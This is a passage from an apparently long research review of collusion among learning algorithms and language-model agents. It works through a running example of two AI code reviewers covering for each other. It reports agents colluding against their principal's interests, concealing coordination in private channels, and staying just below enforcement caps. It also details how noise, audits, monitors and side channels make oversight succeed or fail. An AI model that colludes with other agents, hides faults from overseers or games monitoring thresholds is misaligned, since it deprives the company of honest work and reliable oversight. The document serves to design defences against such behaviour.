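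Green and Porter's firms end a price war after counting a set number of periods, which an algorithm that remembers only the last price can't do. If it produced a lot whenever that price was low, the high output would keep the price low and the price war would never end.

On average, the algorithms avoided this problem by raising output in proportion to how far the last price fell below its usual level. For instance, suppose each seller produces one extra unit for every four units of shortfall. If the price is 20 too low, the two sellers together produce 10 extra units, so the next price is 10 too low and the one after that 5 too low. The punishment fades without either seller tracking how long it has lasted. As in Green and Porter's model, weak demand triggers it just as a defection does. Individual pairs learned quite different strategies, and this pattern appears only in the average over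 all sessions.

Cutting an agent's memory to a single period is therefore a weak safeguard. A longer memory didn't help these sellers, and with three periods the gain fell to 64.5%, probably because a bigger table takes longer to learn. Table size may also explain why sellers with fixed demand did better when they saw only the price, since they then had far fewer numbers to learn than the 3,375 required when they saw each other's output. Simplifying what agents see could make a scheme easier to learn, as long as they can still detect defections.

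The algorithms were identical and needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Few teams of agents will interact for that many periods after deployment, though a developer could run that many in training.

To test whether such training carries over to a new partner, Calzolari and colleagues re-matched algorithms that had finished learning and turned off their random exploration. The profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%, so much of what the algorithms had learned was specific to their old partner. But the gain passed 60% again within a few thousand periods, and the new pairs approached their long-run level in 5 to 10% of the time the original learning took. A company that rotates trained agents every few hundred periods might hold them near the lower level, but the experiment doesn't test this because it changed partners only once.

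### Collusion without punishment

Some learners end up cooperating even though they cannot punish anyone. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which track only the average payoff from each of their own actions. These algorithms don't observe the other player's actions or have any information that another player exists.

Suppose reviewer A learns in this way. If its choices are unrelated to B's, honesty earns 0.5 more than covering on average, and A learns to be honest. But suppose B happens to match A's action in a share *m* of periods, whichever action A takes. A's average payoff is then 1.5*m* − 0.5 from covering and 1.5 − 1.5*m* from honesty, so covering looks better when *m* exceeds two thirds. This comparison is misleading because A's choice in a period does not affect B's choice in that period.

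How often the choices match depends on how much randomness the algorithms use. Douglas and colleagues prove that two copies of the same deterministic algorithm always end up colluding. Given the same history, they make the same choice, so each compares only the outcome when both cover and the outcome when both are honest. Algorithms that keep exploring at a constant rate never collude in the long run, because their random choices are independent.

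If exploration dies out over time, either outcome is possible, and luck in the early periods can decide which one occurs. For the reviewers' payoffs, Douglas and colleagues' approximation gives about a 10% chance of ending in collusion if the probability of exploring falls by 1% each period, and a chance close to zero if it falls by only 0.1%.

Deterministic algorithms can collude even when their settings differ or they start at different times. Douglas and colleagues simulated pairs of upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which add a bonus to actions they have tried less often. When the two had different settings for this bonus, 41.3% of 73,000 games ended in collusion. When one started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 games did. The payoffs varied at random between games, so these percentages don't predict the outcome of any particular game.

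The folk theorem doesn't apply to this kind of collusion. It describes players who cooperate because of how the others would respond to a defection, but these learners can't see a defection and give no weight to future payoffs. Whether they collude doesn't depend on δ or the likelihood ratio *p*/*q*. The company could hide the team score entirely without affecting the collusion, as long as each agent still learns from its own payoff.

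Noise can still disrupt this kind of collusion by making the learners' actions less synchronized. In a pricing simulation, upper-confidence-bound algorithms learned to charge the highest possible price when demand was steady, but generally charged less when demand was noisy.

### Updating at different times

Learners also become less coordinated if they act at different times. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers that change their prices at random moments, and varied the probability that both update at once from 0 to 1.

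Conjeaud and colleagues first tested stateless learners, which have no information about the rival's price. These colluded when they always updated together, but earned roughly competitive profits when they never did. While both sellers charge low prices, each one's estimated value of a low price gradually falls, until both switch to a high price at about the same time and find it profitable. If only one can switch, its rival still charges a low price, so it does badly and switches back. In a version with two prices, the sellers updated together 100,000 times and then separately. After the change, they failed to return to high prices together and ended up charging low prices most of the time.

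These stateless Q-learners colluded when synchronised even though they explored at a constant rate, whereas the constantly exploring bandits never collude. Constant exploration therefore does not prevent collusion for every learner. The difference is probably due to how the learners average past payoffs. The bandits give every past payoff equal weight, so their estimates eventually settle. The Q-learners had a fixed learning rate of 0.1, so recent payoffs always counted heavily and both sellers' estimates kept rising and falling together.

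Conjeaud and colleagues then gave the sellers information about each other. To test whether sellers punished price cuts, they forced one seller to cut its price and compared the reactions with those of untrained algorithms. Sellers that saw the rival's current price remained highly collusive no matter how rarely they updated at the same time, and consistently punished price cuts. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update colluded when updates were mostly simultaneous, but when updates were mostly separate, they hardly punished price cuts and earned little more than sellers choosing prices at random. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten simulations for each timing setting, but the contrast is large.

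Averages may work badly because they hide when a price changed. If a rival charged 2.00 for half the time and then cut its price to 1.60, the average is 1.80, the same as if it had charged 1.80 throughout. When the sellers always update together, the price can't change between updates, so the average is the rival's last price.

Petrol markets offer some evidence on timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to publish their prices and change them simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues say that most academic studies link this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but doesn't require simultaneous changes, and its policy increased competition. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

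Conjeaud and colleagues advise platforms to publish average prices over time instead of current prices. The sellers in their setting see prices without error, so averaging only removes information. This does not conflict with the result that patient agents can benefit when scores arrive in batches, because that result concerns noisy signals.

If a company has accurate records of what its agents did and has to share something, it may therefore do well to share averages. If the scores are already noisy, the theory suggests that delay could help a patient pair of agents. Conjeaud and colleagues didn't test noisy signals, so it's unclear whether Q-learners would find the strategies that benefit from delay.

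### Unequal knowledge of when defecting pays

Agents may also differ in what they know about the current period. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulates two Q-learners that sell the same product and see each other's past prices. Demand is high or low with equal probability, and undercutting the rival is more profitable when demand is high. The table gives each seller's average profit under the most common pricing pattern.

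| Who knows current demand | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |

When only one of two sellers knows the level of demand, the pair earns less than when both know it: 4.2% less at a discount factor (δ) of 0.96 and 43.2% less at 0.76. Less patient sellers, which have a lower δ, often charge less when demand is high if both know demand, because this reduces the temptation to undercut. If only one knows, the other can't tell why the price has fallen, so it treats the cut as a defection and retaliates, and prices end up low at all times.

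For the two reviewers, this suggests telling only one of them in advance which periods carry a bonus for finding faults. If that reviewer refuses to cover in those periods, its partner may see an unexplained betrayal and stop covering altogether. Very patient agents would probably lose little, as the first column shows.

Ye also checked whether the algorithms had learned an equilibrium. With δ at 0.96 and both sellers informed, sellers usually charged a constant price. Undercutting it by the smallest possible amount was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high. With δ at 0.76, when sellers charged less in periods of high demand, forced price cuts were profitable about 55% of the time. The algorithms therefore kept to a pricing pattern that isn't an equilibrium.

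The algorithms also needed more patience than the theory requires. In theory, sellers have to charge less in high demand than in low demand only if δ is below 0.583, but the algorithms most often did so when δ was between about 0.70 and 0.85. A threshold calculated for perfectly rational agents may therefore be too low for agents like these.

In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026), an intermediary knows current demand and decides what to tell the sellers. Market conditions are the same as in Ye's study. According to the theory, patient sellers can jointly earn 17 per period if they know demand and 16 if they don't. When δ is below about 0.59, sellers earn more without the information, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's example.

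The Q-learners did the opposite. In 1,000 simulations for each setting, they earned more with full disclosure when δ was low and more with no disclosure when it was high. The same reversal occurred in a market with differentiated products.

Full disclosure gives the algorithms 484 situations to learn about, compared with 121 under no disclosure, which could make it harder for them to coordinate. But the number of situations can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Ye also tested a policy like the one that Sugaya and Wolitzky found to be optimal for a cartel, in which the intermediary sometimes reports low demand as high. This policy also gives the algorithms 484 situations, yet with the right share of false reports it earned the sellers more than full disclosure at every δ.

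Telling agents in advance when defecting would benefit them would therefore hurt patient Q-learners, even at levels of patience where in theory it does no harm. It would help impatient ones, for which the theoretical case for it is strongest. A company that trains its agents by trial and error should test such announcements at the discount factor it uses in training.

### High prices that need no scheme

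High profits alone don't show that learning algorithms are coordinating. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four electricity generators with a more advanced learning method based on neural networks. Each generator saw its own output and profit and the price at every point in the network, but not the other generators' bids. The training covered 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether the power lines had limited capacity. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three suspicious cases for closer testing.

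In each case, they forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In two of the three cases, some or all of the others lowered their bids for a while and then moved back towards their earlier ones, as in a temporary price war. In the third, none did, but prices were also well above the competitive level, probably because limited line capacity protected some generators from competition.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. Punishment disappeared in both cases where it had occurred, but bids did not consistently fall. A company that shortened its agents' memory and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the scheme had survived, when the remaining problem was market power.

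The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately picked suspicious cases. During training, part of the learning system could also use information about the whole market, although each generator had only its own observations when bidding. The results are therefore weaker evidence about generators that must learn from partial information alone.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

A company that trains its own agents can also choose how they learn. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) consider learners that almost never take an action if some other action would have given a higher payoff in nearly every past period. For the two reviewers, the payoff from honesty is always 0.5 higher than the payoff from covering, whatever the partner does in that period, so two such learners would almost never cover for each other.

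In the market that researchers commonly use to study Q-learning pricing, only the most extreme prices are clearly inferior at first. Once sellers abandon those, other prices become inferior and are abandoned too. Nisan and Zerah prove that two such sellers end up charging within 2ε of the competitive price nearly all the time, where ε is the largest step between neighbouring prices. With the usual 15 prices, 2ε is about 0.1. The competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

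Many standard algorithms belong to this class, but low external regret, a popular guarantee, isn't enough to place an algorithm in it. An algorithm with low external regret earns, on average, about as much as the best single action would have earned against the rival's actual moves. Nisan and Zerah show that two sellers using such algorithms can still collude by switching together between a high price and a much higher one, in proportions that leave no fixed price more profitable. For the reviewers, low external regret would be enough, because always being honest would have earned 0.5 more in every period when an agent covered.

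The theorem doesn't apply to Q-learning because Q-learning takes future payoffs into account. A Q-learner can accept a lower payoff now if undercutting would lead to a price war. Memory alone doesn't exempt a learner from the theorem, since one that runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each remembered situation still avoids dominated actions.

The upper-confidence-bound algorithms that learn to collude must also fall outside this class. They receive only the payoff of the action they took, so they may never get evidence that the other action would have been better.

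An agent that never accepts a worse result now for a better one later can't collude through threats, but it may also be of little use for work that requires investment. Nisan and Zerah regard this inability to wait as the main limitation of such learners, and expect sufficiently clever agents not to be learners of this kind.

### Penalising retaliation during training

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, keep Q-learning but penalize an agent for responding differently to its partner's cooperation and defection. They compare how often the agent takes each action after cooperation and after defection, then halve the sum of the absolute differences. The result is 0 if the agent responds the same way to both and 1 if the two responses have no actions in common. Training subtracts a multiple of this number from the agent's reward.

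They prove that in a two-player game, any scheme held together by punishment requires a difference of at least

(1 − δ) × loss from being punished / range of possible payoffs.

For the reviewers with δ at 0.9, if the punishment is just harsh enough to outweigh the temptation of 0.5, the minimum difference is 0.1 × 0.5/2 = 0.025. The actual difference would usually be much larger. If each reviewer saw what the other did and reacted only to the last period, it would have to cover about 37 percentage points less often after a refusal. A large enough penalty prevents any scheme based on punishment from remaining a stable result of the learning process.

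Sivachandran and Paleja report that their method, which also nudges agents towards competitive behaviour, substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners competing on price or output. It also worked for price-setting agents that use neural networks.

The proof requires the trainer's error rate in recognising defections to be below half of the minimum difference. For the reviewers, that limit is 1.25% when the minimum difference is 0.025. The team score is wrong far more often than this, so the company would have to calculate the penalty from its own review logs.

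The penalty also works only against schemes that rely on retaliation. Two reviewers that cover for each other regardless of what happened before don't vary their reactions, so they would incur no penalty. Bandit learners that have drifted into covering for each other behave this way.

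## Language-model agents under changed observation and oversight

A language model starts with an instruction and the economics in its training data, and it can settle on high prices within a few hundred rounds, while a Q-learning algorithm starts with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to find a scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that models with harmless-looking instructions quickly reach prices above the competitive level, partly because they avoid price wars. Innocent-seeming changes of wording raised or lowered those prices. Fish and colleagues also thought that published antitrust cases and papers, including their own, might influence how later models set prices.

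Experiments that change what language-model agents can see are hard to interpret. If prices fall when a seller can no longer see its rival's prices, it may be because price cuts now go unpunished, as theories of collusion predict. But the seller may also be following a cue in its prompt or repeating a textbook lesson.

### When one seller cannot see the other's prices

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a simple model of monitoring. Two sellers charge an agreed high price until one of them detects a cut, then compete forever. If a seller cuts its price, its rival detects this with probability ρ, and there are no false alarms. Applied to the two reviewers, the model implies that an agent keeps covering if

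δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + ρ),

where ρ is its partner's chance of noticing a refusal. With *g* at 0.5, the threshold is one third when ρ is 1, 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.1. Because the agents never punish bad luck, poor monitoring raises the patience they need but doesn't reduce what the scheme earns, as a noisy team score does.

Each agent's threshold depends on what its partner can see. In theory, the company could therefore end the scheme by hiding all evidence from just one reviewer, since the other could then refuse to cover for its partner and face no consequences.

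Keppo and colleagues tested this with two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, in the pricing market that researchers also use for Q-learning. Each seller's prompt included its own costs and discount factor (0.95 for a patient seller, 0 for a myopic one) but no explanation of how demand worked. With unequal data, one seller saw both sellers' past prices, while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, ending early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. A check with GPT-5-mini had five runs per condition.

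In the table, the profit gain is what the sellers would earn if both charged the average price.

| Sellers | DeepSeek: price (above competitive) | DeepSeek: profit gain | GPT-5-mini: price (above competitive) | GPT-5-mini: profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, equal data | 1.80 (22%) | 0.90 | 2.31 (57%) | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 (10%) | 0.49 | 2.00 (36%) | 0.96 |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 (7%) | 0.36 | 2.09 (42%) | 0.83 |
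| Both myopic | 1.47 (0%) | 0 | 1.05 (−29%) | below 0 |

The DeepSeek results fit the model. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without data held its price at 1.60. The informed seller tried a higher price, but its rival did not respond, and the informed seller eventually undercut it at 1.55.

But the uninformed seller had more evidence than it used. Demand in this market has no random element, so when the rival cut its price from 1.60 to 1.55, the seller's own sales would have dropped by about 9%, and chance couldn't explain the drop. A more capable agent might have inferred the price cut. Keppo and colleagues also didn't test a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices, so their result doesn't show whether prices fell because the sellers had unequal data or because one seller had less data.

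The GPT-5-mini results fit less well. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, far above the 1.92 that would maximise their joint profit, so they gained little from their high prices. Unequal data and unequal patience both lowered prices but brought the sellers closer to the profits of a perfect cartel. Two myopic sellers should have charged 1.47, but they charged 1.05, barely above their cost of 1. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated a high discount factor as a cue to charge a lot and a zero discount factor as a cue to charge very little, without working out the most profitable price.

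### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but with the same demand settings the competitive price falls to about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table uses these lower figures.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
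|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the price that maximises their joint profit. That price is also a round number, so they may have reached it without any calculation. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two. Five never settled within 1,000 rounds, so the table gives the lowest price that any of the five charged in the last round. Adding sellers made coordination harder, but five sellers were still some way from full competition. All the sellers saw one another's prices, so the decline in coordination doesn't test the theoretical limits on how much information a large group needs.

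Mixing different kinds of agents lowered prices much more in some pairings than in others. When Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek seller with a trained Q-learning algorithm, the two never settled on a common price, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. But a large and a small DeepSeek model together charged 21% above the competitive level, almost as much as two large ones. They took more than twice as long to get there, with the small model gradually following the large one's price.

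### Whether anyone would punish a defection

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether a threat of punishment is keeping prices high. Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, typically by 10%. The copy and the original use the same random draws, so almost any difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the cut. A rival that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price, by 29 to 44% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable.

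Of nine language models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This is another reason not to judge collusion from written reasoning alone, as Lee and Park also concluded. The sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study often wrote about avoiding price wars too, but it's unclear whether they would have fought one because the study didn't force a price cut.

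Language models can punish price cuts when instructed to. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed instructions to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut with one period of competition. Cutting the price was then no longer profitable.

Tran and Yu also ran a simulated asset market in which two traders earn more if both trade cautiously, but either can gain by trading harder. When a rival traded harder, Qwen3-8B traders with instructions to punish raised their own trading intensity by 0.34. In another version, the closest parallel to reviewers who see only a pooled team score, the traders saw only the total of all orders, including random ones from other traders. Their reaction fell to 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and trading harder was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the failure of punishment to false alarms. Hiding individual actions behind a noisy total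 therefore ended enforcement, although the researchers had written the punishment rule and the model was weak.

Training can produce high prices with or without punishment. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, by rewarding it for profits. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rival. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The models trained against the price-copying rival and those trained against the undercutting rival could earn the same high profits. Only the latter responded to a price cut, and a 10% cut was unprofitable in just four of nine training runs.

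Similarly, if training had taught the two reviewers that refusing to cover for each other leaves them worse off, they might keep covering even after the company had hidden from each every sign of what the other did.

### A private channel that a monitor reads

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that are supposed to share a goal, such as dividing software tickets among engineers. They gave two agents in each team a channel that the others couldn't read, without suggesting that they misuse it. To measure harm, they calculated how far each agent's result fell short of the best it could have achieved given the others' choices. The pair's advantage is the others' average shortfall minus the pair's own. Another language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

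Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on ten matched problems each. The private channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 on average, a clear effect. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed what the agents did. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain over 50 problems, but the researchers had picked it for the larger test because its first result was high. The channel gave the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

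Even agents told to collude often planned a scheme and then didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents passed over choices that would have served them better, and letting them choose first made little difference. Telling agents to maximise their joint reward gave them a larger advantage than urging them to deceive the others. An overseer who reads only messages would therefore overestimate the damage some pairs do, and one who checks only results would miss their attempts.

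Nakamura and colleagues then tested a monitor on pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude. The monitor, another copy of the same model, read the private channel and posted a description of any coalition talk on the team's public board. They ran 40 ticket problems with and without the monitor, and the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 without it to 0.42 with it. The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 6.06.

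The monitor imposed no penalty, and each problem ended after one set of choices, so the agents had no future cooperation to lose. Exposure must have had its effect within the problem. The other agents may have claimed tickets that the pair had reserved, or the pair may have dropped its plan. To find out whether publicity was necessary, Nakamura and colleagues would have needed a version in which the monitor reported only to the principal. Over a longer period, the pair would also learn from public reports that someone was reading the channel.

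### A written ban and enforced sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a rule in the prompt with a rule backed by sanctions. In their market, two firms decide how much to make of each of two products, and they can collude by dividing the market so that each makes mostly one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the others, and ran 90 games under each of three regimes.

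In the first regime, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public output figures for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended the firm. Every round, both firms read a notice about their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

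The table shows how far the firms divided the market compared with ordinary competition, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 counts as severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average level, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
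| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Firms that ran on different models colluded about as much as firms that ran on the same model. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more when the ban was in place.

The same model reacted very differently to a ban in Keppo and colleagues' market. When they told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive level. The two bans were worded differently, but the difference between the markets may also help explain the contrast. Charging a low price is an obvious way to obey a ban on price collusion, whereas a firm that concentrates on one product may look efficient rather than collusive.

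Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the sanctions so that the chance of a sanction times its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. This is more than deterrence requires when each agent is also tempted to defect, as in the case of the two reviewers.

Knowing they could be sanctioned was rarely enough to keep the firms from colluding. The program acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines in total. In those 81 games, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come after the firms had received a warning or a fine. This result is encouraging for a company that can detect a scheme quickly, but much less so for one whose audits seldom find anything.

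It is also unclear how much real competition the sanctions restored. The program checked for the same signs of market division that the study used to measure collusion, so firms could improve their score by avoiding those signs. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for part of that. The notices also told firms how to recover their standing, so the third regime added instructions as well as penalties. A version with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

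### Watching without punishing

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only what agents were told about being watched. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B set prices for 300 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. In some runs, the prompt said that someone would monitor the agents' behaviour, their thoughts or both, but attached no penalty.

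| Notice in the prompt | Profit gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 (± 0.14) |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.28 (± 0.18) |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.44 (± 0.23) |
| Both monitored | 0.28 (± 0.15) |

The intervals overlap, so even the apparent drop from monitoring behaviour could be due to chance. In one case, when the prompt hinted at collusive practices, adding a notice that someone would monitor the agents' thoughts significantly increased collusion, while their written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

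A profit-maximising agent has no reason to respond to monitoring that has no consequences, so these weak effects do not contradict the theory. They suggest that a company gains little by merely announcing that it is monitoring.

The same study also added fines, set by another copy of the model acting as a "warden". The profit gain hardly changed, at 0.39. But the fines took only a few percent of profits, while full collusion in this market raises profits by about half, so under the theory they should not deter anyone. The fines in *Institutional AI* started at 35% of a round's profit, which may explain why they worked better, although the models and markets also differed.

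Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three ways for a regulator to respond to prices in a market with two sellers: only logging them, giving a seller one chance to revise its price, or vetoing the price. No method worked best for every model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while a request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices past it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three methods.

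The agents' private notes suggest why. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the regulator's cap as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the competitive price as if it had discovered that price in the market. Anto and Vazquez also compared the notes with the agents' public justifications and with a form where agents could disclose their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed how an agent understood the rule.

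An agent that stays just below a cap has learned where enforcement begins, and its behaviour may change as soon as the cap moves. A rule that triggers an inspection after three missed faults could lead one pair of reviewers to stop covering up faults and another pair to cover up exactly two. A company that changes the model behind its agents would therefore have to test its oversight again.

### Incentives, instructions or remembered economics

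One way to separate these influences is to keep the payoffs the same and change only the description. The certification study rewrote its pricing problem in mathematical symbols, without words such as "price" and "profit". The average price rose from 1.67 to 2.83, so high that sellers earned less than they would under competition. The model's ordinary pricing therefore depended on what it associates with those words as well as the profits it observed.

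Tran and Yu instead multiplied every amount of money by ten. This shouldn't change where prices sit on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1), but Qwen3-8B's score fell from 1.86 to 0.98. A researcher who had run only the second version might have mistaken the result for a nearly perfect cartel, when the model was mostly anchoring on the size of the numbers.

These tests used fairly small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. In the certification study, GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions to avoid collusion better than the small DeepSeek model, which raised its prices when given those instructions. But GPT-5-mini's extreme prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment show that a more capable model can also follow the tone of an instruction further than its own profit justifies.

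Payoffs did matter when they were large and the agents heard about them every round, as with the fines in *Institutional AI*. Payoffs during training also shaped what Tran and Yu's models learned. The evidence therefore supports the direction of several theoretical predictions, such as that hiding a rival's prices weakens collusion, much more than it supports any exact threshold. None of these experiments gradually increased the noise in a signal to find the point at which a scheme fails, so a company has no evidence yet that flipping a third of its agents' team scores would stop them from covering for each other.

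The company could run its own test on copies of its two reviewers, separately varying whether they see each other's reviews or only the team score, and whether a discovered cover-up is penalized. In some copies, it would also force one reviewer to refuse to cover for the other, then compare the partner's next reviews with those in an otherwise identical copy. If the partner stops covering only when it can see the refusal, hiding the reviews removes a real threat. If the partner keeps covering whether or not it can see the refusal, no threat of punishment is sustaining the scheme, and the company has to change the agents' instructions or training, or check the work directly.

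## Choosing noise, audits and channels together

If such a test shows that a threat of punishment holds the two reviewers to their scheme, the company can add noise to the team score they see, audit their work, or do both. Noise alone defeats symmetric punishment only when the company flips a third of the scores. Audits alone, if they succeed in one period out of ten, need a penalty worth nearly eight periods of covering. If the company combines noise and audits, smaller amounts of each are enough.

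### How much of each the company needs

Suppose the agents see each score immediately and punish low scores in a way that hurts both equally. In any period of covering, an audit uncovers the scheme with probability *h*. Each agent that covered then receives a penalty *F*, and an agent that refused receives none.

The expected penalty, *hF*, hurts the scheme twice. It lowers what covering earns from 1 to 1 − *hF*. It also raises the temptation from *g* to *g* + *hF*, because an agent that refuses escapes the penalty. If each agent loses future payoff worth *L* after a low score, deterring a refusal requires

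(*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ *g* + *hF*.

Low scores also occur by bad luck, which costs each agent *qL* per period. With the mildest punishment that works, covering therefore earns each agent, per period,

1 − *hF* − (*g* + *hF*)/(*p*/*q* − 1).

Multiplying by *p*/*q* − 1 shows that this is zero or less when (*p*/*q*)(1 − *hF*) ≤ 1 + *g*. The scheme therefore fails at every δ when

*hF* ≥ 1 − (1 + *g*)/(*p*/*q*).

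The table applies this to the running example, with *g* at 0.5.

| Chance of a flip | *p*/*q* | *hF* that ends the scheme at every δ | *F* needed at every δ if *h* is 0.1 | *F* needed if *h* is 0.1 and δ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.625 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.13 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is lower because a successful audit also ends the scheme, so less patient agents have too little future payoff to lose.

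Noise and audits can replace each other because both reduce the same gain of 1 per period. Noise makes the agents lose more of that gain to punishments triggered by bad luck, which leaves less for the penalties to remove. Each also makes the other more effective. Raising *hF* by 0.1 lowers the agents' payoff by 0.13 per period when the company flips no scores, but by 0.26 when it flips 30% of them, because the agents lose more in deterring the extra temptation when scores are noisy.

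If the company can impose a penalty of at most 5, it needs one successful audit every 8 periods when it flips no scores, every 17 when it flips a fifth of them, and every 62 when it flips 30%. The noise is worthwhile if the savings from fewer audits exceed the harm it does to honest work.

Sparing the defector reduces the required *hF* by a larger proportion when the score is noisy. If the company penalised both agents regardless of who refused, the required *hF* would rise from 0.625 to 0.83 without flips, and from 0.08 to 0.21 with 30% flips.

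### When the condition no longer holds

If the company publishes a separate score for each reviewer, the agents can punish only the likely defector, so punishment wastes little. Very patient agents could then keep the scheme going until *hF* was close to 1, at any flip rate below one half, as long as audits were rare and the penalties large. Even with a pooled score, the zero in the table's last row rules out only symmetric schemes. A scheme in which agents take turns covering might survive under that row's conditions unless a second refusal hardly affects the score.

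Releasing scores in batches of *T* multiplies the *p*/*q* − 1 term in the payoff formula by *T*. With 30% flips and batches of five, the *hF* needed to stop very patient agents rises from 0.08 to 0.64, slightly more than would be needed if the company released every score immediately and without noise.

A side channel can do even more damage. Reviewers that compared closely correlated notices never had to punish each other for bad luck, so patient reviewers could also keep coordinating until *hF* was close to 1. A company that relied on an *hF* of 0.08 would then have less than a tenth of the deterrence it needed. The company should settle which signals and channels its agents have before it fine-tunes the noise. If it can't rule out a side channel, it should plan its audits as if the agents saw everything.

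### What noise costs honest work

Rauba and colleagues use the economists' term "agency loss" for the gap between what a principal wants and what its agents deliver. Watching everything would reduce this gap, but the principal would have to process every tool call, document and reasoning trace, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. They list audits triggered by unusual behaviour as an open question. Such audits could raise *h* with little extra work, but agents might learn to stay below the trigger, so giving up random audits altogether would be risky.

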